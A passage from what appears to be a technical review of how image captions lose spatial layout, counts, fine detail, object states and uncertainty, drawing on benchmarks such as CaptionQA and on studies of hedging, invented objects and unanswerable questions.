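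The same goes for orientation. "Tilted" gives neither the direction nor the angle. "Leaning about 20 degrees to the viewer's right and turned slightly away from the camera" gives both but takes fifteen words. Describing the orientation of all twelve objects this way would take 180 words, about as many as a whole CapMAS caption.

### CaptionQA's results on layout

CaptionQA's averages show where this matters. The table gives the lowest-scoring category in each of its four domains under the default prompt.

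| Domain | Lowest category | Mean score | Cannot-answer rate (%) | Next-lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Spatial | 62.8 | 30.6 | Attribute, 69.0 |
| Document | Structural elements | 64.7 | 23.7 | Table elements, 74.6 |
| Embodied AI | Perception | 65.3 | 36.7 | Scene dynamics, 70.1 |
| E-commerce | Visual appearance | 71.8 | 22.6 | Packaging and accessories, 78.8 |

All four are at least partly about layout. The spatial category covers position, orientation, distance, containment and overlap. Structural elements include columns, alignment and the position of labels relative to what they label. Perception mixes spatial relations with colour, shape and material, while visual appearance includes the angle of the photograph, lighting and background. Embodied AI also has a category named for spatial and environment context. It scores higher, at 71.8, but includes easy questions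 such as whether a scene is indoors.

Better captioners reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. On the 1,210 spatial questions about natural images, the averages for individual captioners range from 42.1 to 78.9.

The reader model probably also answers spatial questions wrongly more often than attribute questions. It declines slightly fewer spatial questions (30.6% against 32.5%), yet the spatial score is six points lower. If every question had four options, CaptionQA's scoring rule would imply wrong answers to about 16% of spatial questions and about 8% of attribute questions. These estimates are rough because they ignore yes/no questions, which are common among the attribute questions.

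Short captions mostly leave out layout. When Yang and colleagues asked for very short captions, they got about 22 words on average, and the reader model chose "cannot answer" on 74.2% of the spatial questions. With long captions, which average about 510 words, coverage (the share of questions the model answered) rose by 43.9 points, but accuracy rose by only 35.3 points. The model therefore gained only about 80 correct answers for every 100 extra questions it answered.

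Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the added content is wrong. That is the most likely explanation, but accuracy would also lag behind coverage if the reader model misread an ambiguous "left", or treated a partial description as sufficient and guessed. Structural elements in documents show a similar gap, with coverage up 49.3 points and accuracy up 40.9. Across all 25 categories, the average gains are nearly equal, at 33.1 points for coverage and 34.2 for accuracy, so both layout categories gain less accuracy from the extra text than their coverage would suggest.

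Asking for longer captions changes accuracy by no more than about two points in any category. The default prompt already produces about 356 words, and the long captions add about 150 more.

Captions score about 45% on distance, 52% on orientation and 58% on relative position, compared with 88% on the type of scene. These figures are approximate because they come from a chart. CaptionQA's list of spatial facts gives coarse examples, such as near or far for distance and facing forward or tilted for orientation. If the questions are similar, captions score badly on them even though they don't require exact distances or angles.

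Some of the hardest questions in the benchmark look easy to anyone who can see the image. One asks whether some numbers in a document are to the left of their rows, to the right, above or below. The reader model could not answer it correctly from any captioner's caption. Another asks where some boxes on a set of shelves are relative to some papers, and the reader model answered correctly from about one caption in ten. A captioner that transcribes the numbers and mentions the boxes provides much of what people want from a description, but it may have no reason to say where the numbers are relative to their rows, or the boxes relative to the papers.

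Captions do much better on layout by another measure. Chandrasegaran and colleagues had a language model score captions from 0 to 2 against human-corrected ones, and the small captioner Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 1.60 for spatial understanding. That was the best result among four sizes of the model, the largest with 30 billion parameters. As with CAPEval, though, the comparison can't detect a missing relation if the human-corrected caption also omits it.

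### Asking the captioner for locations

Some of this loss depends on what the captioner writes, which a prompt can change. Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, tested this with computer-generated scenes. Each scene showed one or more everyday objects, such as a chair or a boat, on a plain background. The objects came from eight categories, and each appeared in the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right. In the simplest location tasks, a model had to name an object's location or decide whether two objects in separate images were in the same location.

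The same model answered in three ways:

1. It saw the images and answered with step-by-step reasoning.
2. It first captioned each image in a separate conversation, and then answered from its captions without the images. The captioning prompt asked for the category and location of every object and listed the possible values.
3. It answered from true captions, which a program generated from the data behind the scenes.

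The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the simplest location tasks.

| Model | From images | From its own captions | From true captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5 | 79.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

All three models did better from their captions than from the images. Random guessing would score 37.5% on this mix of tasks, so the smallest model was not far above chance with the images. Its caption gap is about −29 points because it could use the information more easily in words. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model could perceive the locations but did not use them in its reasoning.

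The last two columns are the useful ones to compare when building a captioning system. The smallest model was almost always right with true captions, so text can convey these locations and the model can use them. Most of the 26 points it lost with its own captions must therefore come from locations it got wrong or left out, even though the prompt asked for them. GPT-4o lost under three points in the same comparison. Asking for locations explicitly can prevent omissions but not errors in perceiving the image.

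Asking for locations also avoids having to describe every pair, because twelve objects form 66 pairs but need only twelve locations. If the locations are quadrants and each contains three objects, they determine which object is further left only for the 36 pairs with one object in the left half of the picture and the other in the right, leaving 30 pairs undetermined. A finer grid would determine more of them if the captioner put each object in the right cell.

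The gain was mostly in tasks about location. Replacing images with captions improved the smallest model's scores by an average of 18.3 points on tasks that involved only location, and 3.5 points on tasks that involved only category. On the simplest category tasks, GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model lost 2.0 and 2.7 points, both within the margin of error.

When the smallest model received its captions together with the images, it scored 54.5% on the simplest location tasks, compared with 73.0% from captions alone. Weng and colleagues suggest that the images interfered with its reasoning or overloaded its attention. True captions also did not always beat the model's own. In one task, the model had to pick out objects by location from among several others and compare them. It scored 57.1% with true captions and 77.3% with its own. The true captions were terse and followed a template, which may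 have made them harder to use.

The experiment probably shows close to the most that caption wording can achieve. The captioner was told which two facts to report and had a short list of values for each. A captioner that hasn't seen the question has no such list for a photograph of a cluttered kitchen, and "top left" poorly describes a cup half hidden behind a kettle. GPT-4o also gained much less than the smallest model, so captioners that are already good at locating objects may have little to gain on tasks this simple.

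### How a caption loses a number

Counts don't suffer from the same explosion of facts, since one number per kind of object is enough. Captions lose them in other ways.

A caption can lose a count by using a *vague quantifier*, an ordinary word such as "several", "some" or "a few". Among the sample captions that Chandrasegaran and colleagues print, one mentions five beer taps and another mentions four decorative keys, but two others mention "several giraffes" and "several small ducklings". The last two are true, but a model that reads them can't determine how many animals there are.

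Suppose that when a captioner writes "several jars", the photograph has three jars 20% of the time, four 30%, five 25%, six 15% and seven or more 10%. Even the best reader model, given these percentages, could do no better than answer "four" every time and be right 30% of the time. A reader model can do better when the number is common knowledge. If the caption mentions a string quartet, it can answer that there are four players, but that answer is based on the usual size of a quartet rather than on a count from the photograph.

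A caption can also obscure a count by listing objects without saying whether the list is complete. "A jar with a blue lid, a jar of rice and a kettle" seems to describe two jars, but the picture may contain more, or only one if the jar of rice is the one with the blue lid. Similarly, if a caption mentions no spoons, the picture may have none, or the captioner may have left them out.

A miscount is worse than the missing numbers in these two cases, because the caption gives a wrong number. A long caption in the sample from Chandrasegaran and colleagues describes a volleyball match with "five female volleyball players". It then mentions three players in red and blue, two in yellow and one in black and yellow, which makes six. The human annotators counted seven. A reader model that takes the stated total will answer five, and one that adds up the groups will answer six. A careful reader model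 might notice the contradiction, but it could not work out from the caption that there were seven players.

The corrected version is also inconsistent. It gives seven players and groups that add up to seven, but introduces the last player as "a fifth player".

Some miscounts must start with the captioner's vision. Weng and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which leading VLMs did poorly at counting objects. Other miscounts may depend on what the captioner treats as a separate object. It could include or leave out a jar cut off by the edge of the picture, a jar behind another jar, or a jar reflected in a window, and the reader model can't tell from a bare "five" which choice it made. "At least five jars, with others possibly hidden" is a weaker claim than "five jars", but a reader model can still use it to answer whether there are more than three.

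Some questions require both a count and a layout. A caption can give the correct total number of jars without giving the reader model enough information to work out how many are to the left of the kettle. For that, the model also needs the position of each jar relative to the kettle.

### Missing numbers and wrong numbers

Vague quantifiers in captions are partly deliberate. Chandrasegaran and colleagues prompted the captioner to give an exact number only when the objects are clearly countable, and otherwise not to guess. The prompts for short and medium captions, which make up 90% of the collection, allow "several" or "a group of" when that is clearly correct. The prompt for tags, which are bare lists of keywords, even recommends plurals such as "trees" over numbers.

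This policy reduces false statements by allowing more omissions. That collection was made for training an image generator, and the omissions may matter little for that purpose. A shop that wants to count the boxes on a shelf would need a different prompt, and would then have to measure how often the counts were wrong.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues score counts separately from other content. They had human annotators correct a model's captions for 1,520 images and used the corrected captions as the standard. Common errors that the annotators fixed included counts and spatial relations. A language model then graded the counts in new captions, giving 0 for a wrong number, 1 for a vague term or a partly correct set of counts, and 2 for a complete match. Images whose corrected captions contained no count received no counting grade.

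Ranking a vague term above a wrong number is sensible, but averaging these grades combines the two failures into one score again. In the invented example below, two captioners describe 100 images, and each image has one kind of object to count.

| | Right number | Wrong number | Vague term | Right when it gives a number | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner A | 60 | 5 | 35 | 92% | 1.55 |
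| Captioner B | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 1.50 |

The average grades are almost the same, but the captioners fail in opposite ways. B gives more correct numbers, but A's numbers are much safer to rely on. With A's captions, a well-behaved reader model would reply "cannot answer" 35 times, so the user would know to look at the image. With B's captions, it would pass on 25 wrong numbers without warning. A builder should therefore report all three shares and choose between the captioners based on how much harm a wrong number would do.

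The method also tends to skip hard cases, so the grades probably make counting look easier than it is. The human-corrected captions began as a model's drafts. If the prompts for those drafts discouraged uncertain numbers, the corrected captions will often give no count for crowds and piles either, and counting in those pictures won't be graded. The grader also has instructions to ignore any count that appears in the new caption but not in the corrected one, so an invented number for such a picture does not lower the grade.

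CaptionQA doesn't report results for counts separately. For natural images, its attribute category groups count and quantity with colour, shape, size, written text, material, state and object parts. The category's average of 69.0 and cannot-answer rate of 32.5% could therefore hide very good or very bad results on counts.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide the loss of a count. Suppose the picture has five jars, the caption says "several", and the options are one, two, five and twelve. The reader model will probably pick five. If the options are four, five, six and seven, the same caption is almost useless. A question tests whether the caption conveyed the exact number only if the wrong options are close to the right one or the reader model has to supply a number without options.

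Three jars on a shelf are easier to count than thirteen, and a captioner has more reason to write "several" or "many" as the number grows. Chandrasegaran and colleagues did not split their grades by count, so the grades can't show where exact numbers give way to vague ones or to errors. A builder can find that point by recording the true count for each test image, grouping the images into, say, one to three, four to six, seven to ten and more than ten, and calculating the shares of right, wrong and missing numbers in each group. If wrong numbers become common above six, the captioner could give exact numbers up to six and a lower bound beyond that.

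## Fine detail, written text and the state of objects

Captions usually cover the type of scene, the main objects and a few attributes the captioner picks out. A caption of a street market will probably mention the market, the stalls and a red scooter. It is less likely to mention the scooter's torn seat, the words on its small sticker, or whether the canopy above it is open.

This order of priority is clearest in very short captions. With the 22-word captions in CaptionQA, the reader model declined about 20% of the questions about a product's setting and presentation, such as whether it appears indoors or in someone's hand, but 72.1% of the questions about the text on the same product pages.

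Captioners probably learned to leave out such details largely from their training data. Jain and colleagues found that human captions in a sample from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, average 10 words, while the detailed human descriptions in another collection average 171. A captioner is trained to predict the words of a reference caption, so it is not penalised for omitting what the reference omits. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the caption "a lamp on a table" describes a photograph of a lamp with an urn-shaped ceramic base and carved rings along its stem, next to a spiral-bound notebook.

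People also tend not to mention what is normal. They write "a broken window" but rarely "an unbroken window". If captioners have learned the same habit, they will leave out the facts that someone checking a room or a machine may need to confirm.

### The details that captions leave out

CaptionQA's default prompt produces much longer captions, but they still cover the main content better than the detail. For each domain, the table compares the cannot-answer rates for one main-content category and one detail category.

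| Domain | Main content | Score | Cannot answer | Detail | Score | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Scene-level evaluation | 82.3 | 14.7% | Attribute | 69.0 | 32.5% |
| Document | Content-level evaluation | 79.0 | 20.6% | Structural elements | 64.7 | 23.7% |
| E-commerce | Contextual and scene information | 86.5 | 6.1% | Visual appearance | 71.8 | 22.6% |
| Embodied AI | Activity and task context | 82.5 | 18.1% | Perception | 65.3 | 36.7% |

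The detail category scores 13 to 17 points lower in every domain. In embodied AI, for example, a reader is more likely to learn from a caption what task a robot is doing than what the object in its gripper is made of.

Captions preserve some attributes better than others. For natural images, Yang and colleagues put colour and size at about 75% and texture and material at about 55%. These figures are rough, and the paper's list of attributes for natural images includes material but not texture.

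Material is not especially hard to put into words, though. On shopping pages, the category for product information, which includes colour, material, texture and signs of wear, averages 85.4. The product is the main subject there, and the page often prints "stainless steel" or "leather" next to the photograph, so a captioner can copy those words. In a photograph of a kitchen, nothing prompts the captioner to mention what the kettle is made of.

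Written text follows a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues report about 85% for brand names and 82% for product titles, but 68% for fine print and 65% for specifications. A caption can indicate that it omits small print, as in "a label with smaller text below", or it can transcribe the first three lines of a label and stop without indicating that there are more. The second is more dangerous because the transcription looks complete. If the missing fourth line is an allergy warning, a reader model may infer that the label has none.

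The reader model seems more likely to answer wrongly when a caption omits page layout than when it omits details of an object. In CaptionQA, it answers about 19% of the structural questions on documents wrongly, compared with about 9% of the perception questions in embodied AI, where it more often says that it cannot answer. These error rates follow from the scoring rule if every question has four options, as most questions outside the natural images do. The reader model probably infers a layout from the order of the transcribed text in a document caption, and the page may not have that layout. A caption that never mentions what a cup is made of gives the model less to infer from.

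Captioners can convey a page's layout when it is striking. One CaptionQA question asks whether a table has regular gridlines, and the right answer is that it uses boxed sections and connectors instead. The reader model answered correctly from every captioner's caption.

### Open, closed or crossed out

An object's state is often visible in only a small part of the image, but it can change what someone should do. A valve may be open or closed, a seal whole or broken, and a box on a form ticked or empty. A caption that mentions the valve, the seal and the form but not their states may be useless even though it is true.

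One of the hardest questions in CaptionQA is whether the umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed. It is open, but the reader model could not answer correctly from any of the 24 captioners' captions. Random guesses between the two states would have been right about half the time, so the model must have answered "closed" or chosen the option to decline.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answer nearly all the benchmark's questions correctly from the images, may well have recognised that the canopy was open but left this out of their captions because canopies in use are normally open. The result could also depend on the reader model. This question passed the text-only filter only because Qwen2.5-72B doesn't reliably assume that such a canopy is open. Another reader model might infer it from the phrase "a canopy above the scooter".

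Marks on text are easy to lose because a transcription can be accurate without them. If a handwritten shopping list of milk, eggs and bread has "eggs" crossed out, and an agent keeps only the caption "a handwritten list reading milk, eggs, bread" in memory, it will buy the eggs again. A shop sign with an old price crossed out next to a new one can be transcribed as "$40 $25", which could also be the prices of two sizes. A captioner that transcribes text should report strikethroughs, ticks and handwritten corrections, and state when part of the text is illegible.

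### Unseen or unsaid

Yang and colleagues compare short captions with longer default ones to try to distinguish details the captioner did not detect from those it detected but did not mention. The longer captions raised accuracy by 41 to 56 points for structural elements in documents and text on product pages. The researchers call this a *verbalization bottleneck*, meaning that the captioner has the information but does not put enough of it into a short caption. The embodied-AI categories gained only 6 to 34 points, which the researchers call an *information bottleneck*. They conclude that such images need better visual understanding than current models have.

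The second conclusion does not follow from the gains, because a category can gain little if short captions already covered it. Activity and task context is one of the categories that gained least, yet it has the highest average in embodied AI, at 82.5. A 22-word caption of a robot picking up a cup already gives the activity, which leaves less to add.

It is fairer to compare categories that had similar rates of declined questions with short captions. With those captions, the reader model declined 72.1% of the questions about text on product pages and 73.7% of the perception questions in embodied AI. With the longer default captions, these rates fell to 17.7% and 36.7%, reductions of about three quarters and one half. Perceptual detail is therefore harder to recover by writing more, but this still doesn't show whether the captioner failed to see it.

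Asking the captioner directly is a better test, and Yang and colleagues' results contain most of the data for it. They had seven captioners answer the same questions from the images. The table gives the results for embodied AI. The image figures are again the caption figures plus the published gaps. The last column gives, for the questions missed from the caption, the minimum share that the captioner answers correctly from the image.

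| Captioner | Right from image (%) | Right from caption (%) | Missed from caption but right from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 84.2 | at least 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 82.2 | at least 89% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 95.1 | 67.7 | at least 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 95.1 | 78.1 | at least 78% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 93.6 | 68.7 | at least 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 90.2 | 48.4 | at least 81% |
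| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.1 | 57.1 | at least 68% |

When the reader model works from LLaVA-OneVision's captions, it misses 51.6 of every 100 questions. LLaVA-OneVision itself misses only 9.8 when it works from the images. Even if the reader also misses all of those 9.8, LLaVA-OneVision can answer the other 41.8 questions that the reader misses, which are 81% of the reader's misses.

These figures cover the whole domain, in which 46% of the questions test perception. But even if all the mistakes InternVL3.5 made when given the image were on perception questions, it would still get about 89% of those questions right. InternVL3.5 was not used to select the questions, so the selection did not favour it the way it favoured GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

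In embodied AI, then, the captioner can supply most of the lost detail when asked, although it may not have detected that detail while writing the caption. A different prompt or a later question could therefore recover much of it.

### Running the test on a captioner

A builder can run the same test on the details that matter to an application:

1. Have the captioner describe each image with the application's own prompt.
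2. Mark whether each caption gives the detail correctly, gives it wrongly or leaves it out.
3. In a new conversation, show the captioner the same image at the same resolution and ask about the detail. Repeat this several times with the options in a different order.
4. Ask the same question without the image, to find out how often the captioner can guess the answer.

Each detail then falls into one of six groups.

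| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caption gives the detail correctly | detail kept | caption or answer unreliable |
| Caption leaves it out | unsaid | probably unseen |
| Caption gives it wrongly | misdescribed, but identifiable when asked | misperceived |

The two "right" and "wrong" columns need a correction for guessing, especially for states with only two values. Suppose captions leave out whether a door is open in 100 photographs, half of which show it open, and the captioner answers 80 of the direct questions correctly. If it can identify the state in a share s of the photographs and guesses at random in the rest, then

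s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.80,

so s is 0.60. The captioner can identify the state in about 60 photographs, not 80.

If the captioner doesn't correctly answer a direct question about small print or a distant object, the builder can ask again with an enlarged crop of that area. A correct answer then suggests that the detail was too small at the original input size. If the answer is still wrong, the captioner probably can't recognise the detail, or the photograph doesn't show it clearly enough.

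Yang and colleagues do not publish this breakdown by type of detail. The "know but cannot tell" measure by Liu and colleagues comes closest because it compares captions with direct answers fact by fact.

### Comparing captions with object labels

An easier check is to compare a caption with a list of the objects known to be in the picture. Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-Free Retrieval* for a search system that finds photographs by matching queries against text descriptions. The captioner, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, first described each photograph in detail and then listed its objects with a short description of each. They estimated what this text had lost by comparing it with COCO's labels, which cover 80 object classes. The exact class names matched 69% of the time.

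The remaining 31% can include objects that the descriptions did mention, because exact matching, as Ntinou and colleagues point out, doesn't account for synonyms or paraphrases. COCO's labels include "person", "couch" and "cell phone", so a description of "a woman on a sofa with a smartphone" mentions all three objects but matches none of the labels. Using a list of synonyms or a language model as judge would give a fairer figure.

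Exact matching also gives credit too easily. The word "chair" counts as a match however many chairs the picture has, and whether they are wooden, folded or broken. Objects outside the 80 classes, such as kettles and jars, don't count. A description could therefore match every label and still omit every material, state and line of text. The 69% roughly estimates how well descriptions name common objects, but it provides almost no evidence about fine detail.

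In the same study, searches ranked the right photograph first more often when the text included the object list as well as the detailed description. The share rose from 66.4% to 69.5% on Flickr30K, a standard set of photographs, and from 38.7% to 41.7% on COCO. The same captioner wrote both texts from the same photographs, so its first description had probably left out objects or attributes that it could report when asked for a list. Even with the list, Ntinou and colleagues expect descriptions of crowded scenes and scenes with many small objects to omit a significant amount.

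### Scoring omissions separately from errors

A captioner can avoid mistakes about small details by not mentioning them. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that most existing methods for reducing false statements raise *precision* (correctness) but lower *recall* (completeness). A single score can hide this tradeoff, so several recent tests measure precision and recall separately.

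*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses 160 images with human-written captions to test whether a trained captioner makes fewer false statements because it sees better or only because it has become more cautious. It counts both the claims that the image contradicts and the important facts that the caption leaves out. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) pairs CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, with the share of objects in the reference captions that the new caption mentions.

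Liu and colleagues extend this to twelve kinds of content, including written text, camera angle and colour. To separate omissions from errors, they report precision, recall and a *hit rate*, which measures how often the caption mentions the annotated content, correctly or not. If 100 captions give a sign's text correctly 60 times, wrongly 10 times and not at all 30 times, the hit rate is 70%, precision is 60/70, or 86%, and recall is 60%.

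The method for choosing test items also suits small details. Three VLMs list the objects in an image, a text-recognition program lists any writing, and the test picks one item at random from the combined list. A person would probably pick the most prominent items, which captions already cover. But an object that all three VLMs miss never enters the list, so the test may underestimate how much captioners miss.

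Huang and colleagues include written text and the current state of objects among the ten question categories in CapProbe. Because each question belongs to one region of the image, the results can show whether a captioner mainly misses the background or leaves out details everywhere. They treat "cannot be determined" answers as a sign that the caption omitted something and wrong answers as a sign that it contains an error, but caution that this distinction depends on the reader model.

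*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a caption mentions a particular item, such as a stain. A "no" means that the caption omitted the stain. The paper warns against counting this omission as a false statement, because long captions would then appear to contain fewer false statements simply by mentioning more items.

Separate scores can also show where an improvement came from. Jain and colleagues compared eight captioning methods on 400 images, measuring recall with questions answered from the caption. Precision ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but recall stayed between 0.595 and 0.602. The better methods made fewer false statements but recovered almost none of the missing detail. More specific wording also introduced errors. For example, two of the trained captioners described an abstract driftwood moose as a deer.

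An incomplete reference makes it hard to tell an invented detail from a correct one. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) tests captions of recordings with sound by using them to fill in blanks. Each blank has a "Not Given" option, so the test can separate missing details from wrong ones. The test can't reliably detect details that a captioner invents outside the blanks, because a detail missing from the reference may still be in the recording. If the reference description of the street market doesn't mention the torn seat, a captioner that reports it may get a lower precision score.

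## Uncertainty that the caption does not pass on

Captions also omit how sure the captioner was. Suppose a photograph shows a grey and white dog at a distance, and the captioner gives a probability of 0.55 to a husky, 0.40 to a malamute (a similar, heavier breed) and 0.05 to anything else. It writes "a husky on a porch". For a second, sharper photograph, it gives a husky a probability of 0.99 and writes the same caption. The reader model receives identical text in both cases, with no sign that the captioner gave "husky" a 45% chance of being wrong in the first.

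### How the probabilities disappear

A captioner writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the image and the text so far. The software then picks one token and discards the probabilities. Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023), in *IC3*, a method for combining several captions of one image, write the usual goal as finding the most probable caption C for an image I:

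C = argmax ∏ P(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, I),

where aᵢ is the i-th token. The result is a sequence of tokens without its probability. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities doesn't help someone who sees only one caption. It would sometimes produce "a malamute on a porch", stated just as flatly.

Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so one error can lead to another. After writing "a husky" for a dog whose breed is unclear, the captioner may add blue eyes because huskies often have them.

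Small chances of error add up over a long caption. If a caption gives ten details, each 90% likely to be right and independent of the others, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average one of the ten is false, yet the caption states them all as facts. A CapMAS caption contains about thirty details, and even if each were 99% likely to be right, all thirty would be right only 74% of the time. Errors in real captions tend to cluster, as with the husky's eyes, so more captions are error-free than this calculation suggests.

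A user may need only one or two of the ten details, but doesn't know which ones are doubtful. The average probability of being correct is also 0.90 when eight details are at 0.99 and two are at 0.54. If the caption included these probabilities, the user could check two details instead of ten.

A captioner can also avoid a doubtful claim by using a broader term. "A sled dog" is at least 95% likely to be right for the first photograph. But the caption doesn't show the reader model whether the captioner couldn't identify the breed or had no reason to mention it.

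### Three sources of doubt

Doubt about a detail can come from the image, the scene or the captioner.

| Source of doubt | Example | Useful wording | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, distance or something in the way | a label out of focus | "the label is too blurred to read" | a sharper photograph or another angle |
| A scene with two fair readings | two people gripping each other's arms | "dancing or wrestling" | information from outside the photograph |
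| The captioner's own weakness | a clear photograph of a rare bird | "a wading bird, species uncertain" | a better captioner or an expert |

"Possibly" can express any of these doubts, so it doesn't tell a human reader whether a better photograph would help. It also works poorly for a scene that could fairly be read as either dancing or wrestling, because "possibly dancing" doesn't mention wrestling. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) separates the limits of the image from doubt about the finding. Its list of 42 common hedging phrases leaves out "difficult to assess", which relates more to the image's limits.

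Uncertainty that comes from the captioner's own weakness is the hardest to express, because a hedge depends on the captioner's probabilities. If the captioner assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong species, that number gives no reason to hedge, and including it in the caption would only make the error look more credible.

People also disagree about how much doubt a hedge conveys. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated how confident written answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of a sentence with "might have been" ranged from 45 to 65. The sentences did not describe images, but people would probably disagree similarly about a caption with "might be a husky".

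### Whether hedges track accuracy

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, had five open VLMs describe COCO photographs and collected 25,497 mentions of objects. GPT-4o read the captions without the images and judged whether each mention was an assertion that the object was there. A mention could instead be a hedge ("possibly a remote control"), a denial, or a reference made for another reason, like the mention of people in "a bench for people to sit on". COCO's labels showed which objects were present.

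| Captioner | Asserted objects that were absent (%) | Hedged objects that were absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9 | 54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0 | 51 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7 | 49 |

Hedges seem to track accuracy. With the four newer captioners, a hedged object was six to nine times as likely to be absent as an asserted one. The second column also counts an object as present if a human caption mentions it, so the difference would be somewhat larger if both columns used the same standard.

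But hedges are rare. In captions of randomly chosen photographs, the newer models mentioned an object without asserting its presence in only 4.2% to 5.0% of object mentions, and hedges are only some of these. If hedges make up the same share of these mentions as in the full benchmark, they account for about 1% to 3% of all object mentions. On that assumption, the newer models hedged only between one in twelve and one in six of the absent objects that they either asserted or hedged, so although a hedge is a useful warning, its absence gives little reassurance that the object is present.

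*VisionTrap* (2025) found a similar preference for confident language when models explained their answers to unanswerable questions about images. In these explanations, "is" appeared 2,033 times and "likely" 123 times. This comparison is weak evidence, since "is" also appears in hedged sentences such as "it is likely a husky".

Some common measures may discourage hedging. CHAIR counts an absent object as an error whether the caption asserts or only suggests it. For the four newer captioners, 28% to 37% of the objects that CHAIR counts as invented are mentioned without being asserted. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model could therefore improve its score by hedging less, without inventing fewer objects.

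A caption can hedge too much. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions for blind and low-vision people, warns against both confident wording when the model is uncertain and hedging on accurate information. If every statement includes "possibly", the word no longer helps anyone decide what to check.

### What captioners invent

When a caption states a doubtful reading as fact, the statement may be false. The table above suggests that newer captioners invent fewer common objects than LLaVA-1.5, but still get between one in eighteen and one in eleven of the objects they mention wrong. COCO's labels miss some objects, so the true error rates may be a little lower.

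Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, found higher rates with older captioners. GPT-4o judged that 17% of the objects named by LLaVA-7B-v1.6 were absent from the images, and 20% of those named by Share-Captioner. The rate was 19% for the short texts that originally accompanied the images, so the researchers conclude that the rate does not depend on caption length. But people wrote those texts, which came from the web, and people often mention things that a picture does not show. The comparison therefore changes the writer as well as the length.

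Objects mentioned later in a caption seem more likely to be invented. Hsu and colleagues measured how well an object's position in the caption separates invented objects from real ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Position alone gave 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.67 to 0.72 for the newer models. The captions had at most 128 tokens, so the study doesn't show how reliable the last paragraph of a much longer caption would be.

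Captioners often invent things that usually accompany what they have described, such as a fork next to a plate. Yu and colleagues compared the probability a VLM gave each word in a caption with and without the image. Words that were very probable without the image were more likely to be inventions, although the scores of invented and correct words overlapped heavily. Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of each captioner's language model as it read the caption without the image. The classifier detected 35% to 68% of the invented objects and wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones.

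There is less evidence on other kinds of content. Yu and colleagues mention that captions often get colour, counts and spatial relations wrong, but don't give a rate for each. The figures from Hsu and colleagues cover only COCO's object classes, so they can't show whether a captioner is more likely to invent a kettle or the kettle's colour.

### Signals inside the model that do not reach the text

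Two studies from 2026 found that VLMs often have internal signals that a question cannot be answered, but answer it anyway. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of videos and questions, in which only one member of each pair has a definite answer. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable member, and in 500, the video stops before an unpredictable event, such as a dice roll, ends. The other 702 pairs use the same video for both members but make one question unanswerable, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that does not appear.

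The score rewards a model for declining only when it should:

score = accuracy on answerable questions × max(0, correct refusals − false refusals).

Correct refusals are the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and false refusals are the share of answerable questions it declines. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

When the prompt did not mention declining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the sixteen VLMs tested, 0.292. It declined 49% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort declined only 10%. When the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 86% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30%, but its false refusals also rose, from 1.5% to 4.9%.

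Pramono and colleagues looked for an internal signal by training simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained each classifier on one kind of pair, such as hidden outcomes, and tested it on another, such as flawed questions. The AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. It stayed similar when they kept only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered confidently, so the signal was usually present even when the answer did not reflect it.

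They then shifted the activations along the direction that separates unanswerable from answerable cases. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", this raised refusals of answerable questions from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, refusals rose only from 0% to 1%. In this model, then, the signal can cause refusals, but the ordinary prompt almost entirely prevents them. The effect of the prompt was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA.

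*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap with unedited photographs. Its dataset excludes questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Of the 1,852 questions that remained, half could not be answered from the photograph. On the 300 test questions, the paper compares how models did when asked to answer and when asked to judge whether the question could be answered.

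| Models | Task | Unanswerable questions recognised (%) | Answerable questions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | answer the question | 11.4 | 100.0 |
| | judge whether it is answerable | 78.0 | 77.2 |
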